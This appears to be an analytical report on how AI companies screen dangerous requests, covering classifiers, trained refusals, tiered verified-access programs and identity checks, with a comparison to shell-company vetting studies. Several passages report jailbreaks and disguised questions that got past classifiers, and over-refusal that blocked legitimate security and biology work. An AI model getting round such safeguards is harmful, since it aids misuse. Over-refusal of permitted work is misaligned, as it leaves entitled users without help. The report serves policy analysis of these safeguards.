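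The evidence on robustness is also weaker than the ranking suggests. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious break, which took 30 hours to find. If the attempts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.0001 to 0.028 breaks per thousand attempts, which includes the previous system's rate of 0.019. Experts outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

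Disguising a question to get it past the classifier can also make the model's answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to questions from a difficult science test, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A novice who gets past the classifier this way may receive wrong instructions and be unable to tell.

OpenAI also screens biology in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first identifies exchanges about biology, and a second classifier, which uses more computing, examines them. An honest biology student will routinely trigger the first stage, but this only uses some extra computing, because the first stage refuses nothing. For cybersecurity, OpenAI lists Astra's trained refusals and monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. OpenAI has also added a monitor to all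 external use of Astra with tools, which it says requires significant computing. This monitor looks for misbehaviour by the model itself, so it isn't a check on customers.

### One model under two names

Cybersecurity is much harder to screen than biological weapons, because programmers discuss flaws in code all day, while few ordinary conversations come near the latter. To deal with this, Anthropic released one model under two names in June 2026, as its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier fires, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

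The gap between the two is large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in Firefox. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across the company's cyber tests, so it performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. The tests used undisguised requests, so they don't measure how well the classifiers withstand jailbreaks.

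Anthropic reports that an external bounty program for Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Another tester tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on single harmful cyber requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models because of a more limited failure. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same, and argued that the request fell within the safety margin. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted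 the controls on June 30.

### What Fable blocks, and for whom

After the relaunch, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are trained to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, developing malware, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, moving from one compromised machine to another | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
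| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The hospital tester's request for an exploit belongs to the high-risk dual-use category. Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier can't determine either from the text of the request, so even a perfect one would have to block both the tester and the criminal, or neither.

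Anthropic accepts that defenders regularly practise evading security software and copying data out of a network, but it prohibits help with these tasks because it judges that attackers gain far more from it. The boundary between allowed and blocked requests can move. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software is sold. Attackers more often work from compiled programs because they lack the source code.

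Vetted customers face a shorter list of prohibitions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent at every access level. But approved testing teams can develop offensive tools and imitate real attackers, which often involves malware and evasion. Vetted customers using Mythos therefore appear to be allowed some of what Fable's classifiers block for everyone, although ransomware for extortion is still prohibited.

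### How much honest work the classifiers stop

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure counts correct fallbacks too, so it is only an upper limit on the disruption to honest users. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% in the table above, which counts single queries on a much narrower subject.

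An average over all users is a poor measure of how often the classifiers interrupt security workers. If security workers accounted for one session in a hundred, the classifiers could interrupt every one of those sessions and the overall figure could still be below 5%. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi reported that Fable wouldn't discuss its own safety document but that the classifiers hadn't otherwise got in the way. Security testers would probably have been interrupted much more often.

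Neither the launch post nor the relaunch post gives a false-positive rate for security work, but Anthropic says many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 has significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with and without Daybreak Blue gives a better idea of the scale, though it measures refusals and classifiers together and includes work that OpenAI meant to block.

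A company can block fewer harmless requests without simply raising the classifier's threshold. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology-related requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Most of the improvement was for people asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework. Fable still passed on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, because better rules can help a classifier tell homework from weapons research but not a vaccine developer from someone posing as one. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate.

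### A safeguard the company can switch off

For the vaccine developer and the hospital tester, the advantage of a classifier over a trained refusal is that it sits outside the model, so the company can switch it off for one customer and leave it on for everyone else. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and Anthropic only has to change which safeguards run around them. Even the probe, which uses the main model's activations, does not change the weights.

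Anthropic can also loosen the safeguards in one domain for selected users while keeping those in another. In the Cyber Verification Program, a business customer's administrator can give the looser cyber settings to one workspace or staff role, and the biology safeguards stay in force throughout. At Fable's launch, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry classifiers for some life scientists and leave the cyber ones on.

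A trained refusal is part of the weights, so every customer who uses those weights gets it. To offer testers a more permissive version, a developer would normally have to train, test and run a second model. Astra's stricter boundary for high-risk accounts is a partial exception, but OpenAI had to train that behaviour in beforehand. OpenAI can't remove an unwanted refusal for one customer the way it can turn off a classifier.

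This gives developers a reason to train the model to refuse requests they would refuse from anyone, such as requests for ransomware, and to leave dual-use requests to classifiers that they can later switch off. The division isn't clean in practice. Anthropic warns approved security customers that classifiers may still block permitted work and that the model itself may still refuse it.

Anthropic can also offer some of Mythos's abilities without giving the user an exemption. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning product that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers can't prompt the model, so they can't ask it for an exploit. The product therefore suits a hospital that wants to fix its software, but not a tester the hospital has hired to break into it.

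A developer must be able to identify its users to switch a safeguard off for the right ones. When the June export controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

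## Identity checks and access tiers

To loosen its safeguards for the hospital's tester but not for the criminal, a company has to work out which of them is applying. It might check that a person with the applicant's name exists, that the applicant is that person, that the testing firm named on the form is a real business, and, hardest of all, that the exploit is for a legitimate purpose, here a test the hospital has agreed to.

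### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program is now called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the program's principle that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly but "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and turn on an account setting that requires two secure ways of signing in. OpenAI requires one of these to be a hardware security key, a small device that stores a secret nobody can copy off it. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count as one. The applicant can start the identity check only after meeting these requirements. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI runs the check through the verification company Persona,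 and that it consists of a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

The ID check connects a real person to the account only at the start. The key makes it likely that the same person is still using the account months later, because a thief with the password would also need the device. Individuals who remove the key or turn the setting off can lose their approval, and must then repeat the identity check and review.

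Organisations follow a separate process. OpenAI may ask about their security work, how they plan to use the models and in which workspace. It also considers how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and a commercial contract doesn't guarantee access.

OpenAI gives approved customers one of two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue is for work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on the customer's or a client's systems, and for research into new flaws. The tier determines which models OpenAI relaxes safeguards on.

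| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
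| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

When OpenAI launched the two tiers in August, it offered both to individuals. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, although a few have Red by exception. An independent researcher can therefore loosen the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newest models. Customers with only Blue also don't get the combination of Blue and Astra that OpenAI tested before release. OpenAI says it is working on this.

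The tiers also differ in which safeguards they relax. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removes the screening around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. OpenAI measured how often models would respond to advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, so removing the screening made almost no difference on these requests. OpenAI had to train a second model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed only 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

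GPT-6 Cyber has the tightest controls. The customer's organisation needs Red and a further approval for this model, and must put the network addresses it will use on an allowlist. A stolen API key (the string of characters a program uses to log in) won't work from an unlisted address.

After an organisation is approved, the usual safeguards still apply until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular staff or projects and users switch it on for their requests. This limits how many people can misuse the organisation's access and makes it less likely that an ordinary employee's agent runs with loosened safeguards by accident.

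### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program sorts customers into three tiers by the work they do. All three tiers include the Mythos models, and Anthropic relaxes the cyber safeguards to suit each tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems or transfers between banks |
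| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic has widened access to Mythos since the limited release in June. By December, an independent researcher with a paid plan could apply to use the newer Mythos models for defensive work and expect an answer in two days.

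For Defense Access, Anthropic verifies the person or business, reads a description of the work and has the applicant accept the terms. An organisation must also attest that it has certain security controls, which from December 15 include phishing-resistant sign-in methods. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of real security work. A testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a client reference or redacted report from the past year. Anthropic prefers links to registries it can check itself, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

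The hospital can't apply on its tester's behalf, because Anthropic wants the testing firm to do so. To use the model for clients, the firm needs Red Team Access and then a second approval, which takes about a week. A freelance tester who applies as an individual can get only Defense Access, which covers independent research but not client work. OpenAI would let the same freelancer use Blue on the hospital's systems with the hospital's explicit authorisation, but only with the models whose restrictions Blue loosens.

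In October, Anthropic listed five grounds on which an organisation might not get access, a list that the December version of the page leaves out:

- its main business falls outside defence;
- Anthropic can't confirm who it is and what it does;
- it operates somewhere with legal or regulatory problems, or where someone might divert the capabilities or compel it to hand over access;
- it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which increases the risk that capabilities are passed on or repurposed;
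- it doesn't meet the requirements of the tier it applied for.

An applicant could fail on any of these grounds without any sign of wrongdoing. For example, an honest security firm could fail because of its country's laws, even if Anthropic had no doubts about the firm itself.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Applicants must show authority to test such systems and explain what Red Team Access prevents them from doing. Members of Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic access scheme, move to this tier without new approval for current models. A government can check things that a company can't, such as intelligence about an applicant. It also has its own interests in which foreign organisations get the most capable tools. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible,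 in the US and abroad.

### Biology and Google

Biology programs are mostly for institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations the company's general models for legitimate life-science work. Applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for the organisation, and a research purpose that fits its mission. The last condition lets OpenAI partly check the stated purpose, for example by comparing a request to study vaccines with the institute's public work. The form also covers internal controls, such as a named person responsible for insider threats, and requires organisations to tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

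OpenAI runs a separate program for GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug discovery. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), customers must do research with a clear public benefit, have safety oversight, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. The program opened to business customers in the United States in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also announces access for vetted developers and government partners who work on defences against biological threats.

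Anthropic has moved more slowly. Its *Expanding support for scientists* reports that in August, Fable still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. Principal investigators (scientists who lead a laboratory) could get a team plan by verifying their status, but the plan gave biologists only the weaker Opus models. Anthropic was working with the US government to build an access program for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants.

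Google has a smaller role in this system. In April 2025, it offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, to selected organisations and professionals on request. It also sells Claude through its cloud service, but Anthropic decides which of those customers join the Cyber Verification Program, and they must agree to share data with Anthropic before they can use it.

### What each step establishes

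Some steps in these programs test identity well, while others test purpose only indirectly.

| Step | What it can establish | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Government photo ID | A person with this name exists | Someone else may be holding the ID |
| Live selfie | The applicant matches the photo | The applicant may mean harm |
| Hardware key | The person signing in has the approved user's device | The user may have lent or sold it |
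| Business registration number | The organisation is on an official register | It may do no real business |
| Company email address and administrator role | The applicant has some position there | The organisation may be a front |
| Accreditation or credited flaw | The organisation or its staff have done real security work | The next job may be unauthorised |
| Client reference or redacted report | An earlier job was probably genuine | The next one may not be |
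| Description of the work and signed declaration | What the applicant says the purpose is | The statement may be false |

Evidence of past work is the best available test of an applicant's purpose, because few criminals would do a year of legitimate consulting to pass a review. But it covers only the firm's history, and a skilled attacker can earn a CVE credit by reporting a real flaw. For each new job, Anthropic relies on the applicant's confirmation that someone with authority over the systems has approved the test, and its list of evidence doesn't include a letter from the organization being tested.

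OpenAI's biology form similarly requires the applicant to warrant that every answer is true, and a false answer is a breach of contract. That may deter a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but a criminal who expects to disappear has little reason to worry about it.

The AI companies ask more about purpose than banks do, and apparently less about ownership. A bank must identify a corporate customer's beneficial owner, but Anthropic's list of what organisations should prepare doesn't mention owners.

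### The case for access controls

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the fullest argument for this approach. It begins with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so might someone trying to make a virus evade the immune system, so whether a model should answer depends on who is asking and why.

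Trained refusals and classifiers can't distinguish attackers from legitimate users, because they work mostly from what the user has typed. Wybitul adds that removing dangerous knowledge from the model would take it away from everyone. He also argues that better resistance to jailbreaks wouldn't help, because an attacker who asks an ordinary question doesn't need a jailbreak.

The proposed solution gets the context from outside the conversation. Experts would divide sensitive knowledge into categories and attach a check to each. In Wybitul's biology example, basic knowledge is open to all, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier identifies the category of an answer, and the system looks up whether the user has passed the required check. If not, it can refuse and tell the user which check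 to complete. If the classifier isn't sure, the system can answer but keep a fuller log.

Wybitul argues that identity checks reduce wrongful refusals without making honest users worse off. A company can ask for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, so honest users can either verify themselves and get an answer or accept the refusal they would have had anyway. Safety doesn't suffer as long as the check deters nearly all attackers.

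Whether a model should answer approved users depends on how well the check screens out people who mean harm. Under the scoring scheme used earlier for refusals, answering is worthwhile if fewer than 1 in 11 of the people asking mean harm. Suppose a fifth of those who ask for a certain exploit do. If 90% of honest applicants pass a check and only 10% of dishonest ones do, the harmful share among approved users falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or about 2.7%, and the model should answer them. But if 80% of dishonest applicants also pass, as they might with a simple ID check, the share is still about 18% and the model should refuse.

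With these numbers, the company should relax the safeguard only if honest applicants pass at least 2.5 times as often as dishonest ones. If a harmful answer is ten times as damaging, the ratio must be at least 25. This supports asking for much stronger evidence at the higher tiers. An ID check alone may still deter people who fear being traced. Wybitul values cheap checks, at under $2 per user, mainly for this deterrence and for later investigation.

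Reducing wrongful answers is harder, because the company has to restrict help that anyone can now get. To stop attackers from splitting a harmful project into innocent questions, Wybitul proposes requiring credentials for those questions too. To estimate the share of conversations this would affect, Wybitul searched the topics of a million Claude conversations for words connected with the biology of pathogens. Matching topics accounted for 0.85% of the conversations, which Wybitul treats as the upper limit even for a badly calibrated system. For comparison, the paper cites the roughly 0.5% of queries that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly refused.

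The estimate is useful but understates the burden on the people affected. The conversations came from Claude's free and Pro plans, so they leave out the companies and laboratories that probably ask more such questions. Most of the 0.85% would also fall on people who work in or study biology. Still, verifying once is much less of a nuisance than being refused every time. The proposal suits cybersecurity less well because the harmless parts of an attack are ordinary programming questions, and a company would have to verify a large share of programmers to cover them.

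The access programs of late 2026 mainly let verified customers do work that the companies block by default, while leaving ordinary coding help open to everyone.

Wybitul also considers ways to give different users access to different capabilities. Training a separate model for each group would be robust but impractical if it required dozens of models, although OpenAI does this for a few groups with its Cyber models. A more speculative idea is to store specific knowledge, such as virology, in a small module inside the model. When the model needed that knowledge, the module would activate and the system would check the user's credentials. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid the check would also lose access to the knowledge. Nobody had tested this method when Wybitul proposed it.

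Access controls also lose value if attackers can get similar help elsewhere. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a smaller model can come closer to a larger one's capability if it computes for longer. A malicious user may then prefer an open-weight model, which anyone can download, to a closed model with an identity check.

### Privacy, exclusion and forged credentials

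Identity checks connect a person's legal name to what they ask a model. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks, and suggests clear privacy policies and tools that let reviewers study usage without reading individual conversations. Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID images and selfies, and that Anthropic doesn't copy them or train models on them and opens the records only when needed, such as to review an appeal. This limits how many places hold a copy of someone's passport. But OpenAI also uses Persona, so a breach at Persona could expose applicants to both companies' programs.

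The record of what a virologist or security researcher asked may be more sensitive than their passport photo, and keeping the photo elsewhere doesn't protect that record. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reports that users were unhappy, and that Persona had recently met similar complaints in a failed attempt to introduce its checks at the messaging service Discord. Anthropic replied that the checks applied to a small number of cases of apparent fraud or abuse. That answers an ordinary user's worry about having to show ID, but it doesn't help security professionals, who must be verified to get access.

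One objection to identity checks is that they exclude honest people who lack the right credentials. On OpenAI's forum, in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, researchers in Brazil and Taiwan complain that they can't get access without an institutional account. A forum thread doesn't show how common this is, but such cases are predictable because OpenAI's biology program accepts only organisations and individual Daybreak access isn't available in every region. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which covers selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, acknowledges that the standard safeguards create high friction for some researchers with beneficial aims.

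Exclusion also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that advantage in the security industry used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. The organisations OpenAI named in April as supporting its program include Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cisco and CrowdStrike, which already had large security teams. SpecterOps, a security firm with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, says the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved in weeks of intermittent effort. A small competitor without approval has to do that work more slowly.

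Wybitul replies that developers should work with regional authorities and manually approve people who face structural barriers. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by accepting alternative evidence from smaller testing firms. Applicants for a higher tier can also use a lower one while they wait. OpenAI has committed $10 million in free model use to teams that protect software, including small specialist firms. These measures help organisations with some track record much more than newcomers with none.

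The claim that verification leaves nobody worse off also assumes that the default for unverified users stays the same. Once a company has a program for professionals, it can block more by default and tell those who complain to apply, so unverified users would lose help they might otherwise have kept. Anthropic planned to block high-risk security work for Fable until it could limit access to known good actors, which suggests that decisions about default blocking and verified access are connected.

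Wybitul calls verified credentials hard to fabricate but doesn't discuss forgeries. Companies can make forgery harder. Anthropic, for example, rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs, and wants the name on any certificate to match the applicant's. Checking a certificate in the issuer's registry is a stronger safeguard, because a forger would also have to alter the issuer's record. But these measures don't stop a criminal who uses genuine documents, takes over an approved account or applies through a shell company.

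### Mistakes in vetting

Both companies admit to errors. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and withdrew access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised, asked these users to verify again under its current rules, and warned that reapplying might not restore their access. Its notice doesn't give the number of accounts, the date, or the nature of the fault. Since OpenAI withdrew access, it had probably approved some people without a complete check. Any dishonest users had used models with looser safeguards until then. The withdrawal also removed access from honest users who had done nothing wrong.

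In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake, and offered an appeal form. Applicants can now try again after seven days. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so an honest applicant may not know what to correct.

Neither company attaches an error rate to these admissions. The case for access controls depends on how much more often honest applicants pass than dishonest ones, and without those rates outsiders can't tell whether the checks are strict enough. Even the companies can measure only part of this, because a dishonest applicant who passes and is never caught looks the same to them as an honest one.

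### Legal duties to identify customers

Unlike the banks' checks, the AI companies' vetting programs are largely voluntary. Anthropic gives compliance with legal obligations as one reason for its identity checks but doesn't name the obligations. American sanctions law bars companies from serving certain people, which gives them a reason to identify their customers, but it doesn't require them to check passports. The state laws on frontier AI mainly concern transparency and incident reports. The short-lived export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came closer to requiring companies to identify users, because the controls depended on nationality.

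The main American attempt to create a general duty to check customers' identities concerned cloud providers, which rent out computing power. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, make foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting duty from President Biden's AI order of October 2023. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order. The 2021 order remained, but it only instructs the department to write a rule, and cloud providers have no duty until there is one. The proposal also would not have applied to someone asking a finished model for an exploit, because it covered customers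 who rent computers to run their own software.

California's legislature passed a similar duty for operators of large computing clusters in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require providers of services that generate text, images or sound to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or national ID number. The rules are mainly about false and illegal content online. They make it easier to trace a user after misuse, but they don't require providers to find out what the user wants the model for.

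## Shell companies, resellers and stolen accounts

A criminal who would fail vetting under their own name can apply through a company that hides its owner. They can also avoid vetting by buying access from a reseller or taking over an account that has already passed. The evidence on shell companies is unusually direct because researchers have twice posed as customers and asked thousands of firms to sell them one.

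### Thousands of emails to company sellers

Corporate service providers charge between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars to set up a company, sometimes within hours. The company can hold bank accounts and property even if it does no business. FATF's rules require that the authorities be able to find its beneficial owner. This usually depends on whether the provider asked the customer for proof of identity.

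The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether providers ask customers for identity documents. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes both rounds of the experiment. In the first, around 2010–11, the team used web searches to find 3,773 providers in over 170 jurisdictions and approached them 7,146 times by email, posing as 21 invented consultants. Each consultant said he wanted a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential, the reasons real customers most often give. He asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would have to send.

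If a provider didn't answer within about a week, the team wrote again. If the answer left out the documents, the team asked about them. It approached each provider twice, at least three months apart, to lower the risk of discovery. The second round, in 2020–21, used nearly the same design, with about 5,400 approaches. The team sorted every result into one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What the provider did | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
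|---|---|---|---|
| No response | Never answered | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | Declined the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Compliant | Required a certified copy of photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Partially compliant | Required photo ID, but not a certified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Non-compliant | Offered a company with no ID at all | 8.7% | 10% |

Findley, Nielson and Sharman report in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that 22% of the providers that replied in the first round asked for no ID. The share rises to 48% if replies that accepted an uncertified copy also count as failures. (The published percentages don't add up to exactly 100.)

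Offers without ID were slightly more common in the second round, but Findley and colleagues warn against reading much into the change. Their second search was more thorough and may have found more firms that never answer foreigners. The industry had also changed, and some providers had closed, including Mossack Fonseca, the firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak. Refusals rose too, so some providers may have become more careful. Findley and colleagues conclude only that it is hard to argue that the rules had become more effective over the decade.

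The experiments measured only offers. A provider might still have asked for a passport before completing a sale, so the true failure rate could be lower than 10%.

### Strict laws and lax firms

Providers in rich countries did worse than those in the offshore centres that rich countries often accuse of helping launderers. American providers stood out for how rarely they asked for ID. Of the 660 replies they sent, 274 offered a company without ID, only 62 asked for any, and 324 were refusals. They left 78% of approaches unanswered, perhaps because many serve only domestic clients.

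Offshore centres probably did better because FATF and the United States had pressed them for years to tighten their laws. This suggests that outside pressure can change what firms do, which is encouraging for anyone who wants AI companies to vet customers. Laws alone are a weaker guide to how firms behave. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compares the behaviour of 1,639 firms with the grades FATF gave their countries. A country's grade on the rule about beneficial owners explained less than 4% of the variation in what its firms did, and its grades on customer checks explained almost none. In Findley and colleagues' comparison, a broader index of financial laws explained more, about 17% of the variation between jurisdictions.

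An AI company's published vetting policy, like a country's laws, describes what people are supposed to do. Outsiders could estimate the error rates of reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which neither company publishes, by applying under invented identities, much as Findley's team approached firms that sell shell companies.

### What repeated tries do to a good check

Findley and colleagues express their results as a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer has to approach to get an offer that doesn't require ID. A lower count means an easier purchase. If each approach succeeds with probability p, the count is 1/p, so a 5% success rate gives a count of 20.

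Some customers will succeed sooner than the average and others later. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula applies to repeated jailbreak attempts. With p = 0.10 and n = 10, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. At that value of p, the customer is more likely than not to have succeeded by the seventh try.

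The first three rows below use the counts from the first round, and the last is a hypothetical stricter check.

| Providers | Average tries needed | Chance within 10 tries | Chance within 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries (OECD) | About 10 | 65% | 93% |
| Developing countries | 12 | 58% | 89% |
| Offshore centres | More than 25 | Under 34% | Under 64% |
| Hypothetical check with 1% failures | 100 | 10% | 22% |

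These figures assume that the customer picks providers at random. A criminal could ask around to find lax ones, and would then need fewer tries.

Repeated tries also weaken the case for access controls. In the earlier example, everyone had one try at a check, which 90% of honest applicants and 10% of dishonest ones passed. The company should relax its safeguards only if honest applicants passed at least 2.5 times as often as dishonest ones. If dishonest applicants get five independent tries, 41% of them pass at least once, so honest applicants pass less than 2.5 times as often even if all of them get through. A company that lets people reapply therefore has to recognise those who come back under another name.

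### Suspicious customers and ordinary ones

Under FATF's rules, firms should check riskier customers more closely, so Findley's team varied who was asking. The low-risk consultant came from a rich country with little corruption. Another worked in government procurement in a very corrupt country. A third came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. The table gives the share of approaches that led to an offer without ID and, in brackets, the share that got no reply.

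| Customer | Firms outside the US | US firms |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 8.7% (44.9%) | 11.1% (72.6%) |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% (53.6%) | 10.1% (78.2%) |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% (58.1%) | 5.8% (82.2%) |
| Offers to pay extra for confidentiality | 6.0% (49.9%) | Not tested |

The corruption profile made almost no difference to the offers. The terrorism profile cut them by more than a third, but outside the United States this was mostly because more firms didn't reply. Some may have ignored the email because it worried them. Of the firms there that did reply, 37% asked for certified ID, only slightly more than the 34% that asked the low-risk customer for it.

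Findley, Nielson and Sharman then tried to open bank accounts, the next step a launderer would take. In *Banking bad?*, they describe forming real shell companies and using them to approach internationally connected banks around the world. Some companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, while others looked harmless. The banks treated both kinds almost the same in how often they engaged, how often they offered an account and how well they identified the owners.

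The banks were just as insensitive to the amount of money on offer, so greed doesn't explain this well. Findley and colleagues think the banks may simply have been following routines. FATF's president complained in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers took a "tick-box approach", checking that customers had filled in the forms correctly without looking at the real risks.

This finding is more relevant to AI vetting than the 22% figure is. The company sellers were mostly small firms, many of them unregulated, so we can't assume that OpenAI or Anthropic would have the same error rate. Large banks are more like AI developers because they have compliance departments and a reputation to protect. Both AI companies ask for more evidence at higher tiers, which is a sensible response to risk. But within a tier, a reviewer with a long queue of applications could still end up using the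 same checklist for every applicant.

A shell company would help a dishonest applicant meet only part of that checklist. It has a genuine registration number but no accreditation, certified testers or past clients, so it is much less useful for getting Red Team Access than for getting into programs that mainly confirm that a business exists.

### Registers of owners in the United States and Britain

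A government register of beneficial owners could make it easier to find out who is behind a shell company, and the United States briefly had such a register. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and companies began reporting their owners to FinCEN in January 2024. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted domestic companies. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that a final rule made the exemption permanent on August 14, 2026. Foreign companies that register to do business in an American state must still report their foreign owners, unless another exemption covers them. Randall (2026) reports in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* that about 99.9% of companies are now exempt.

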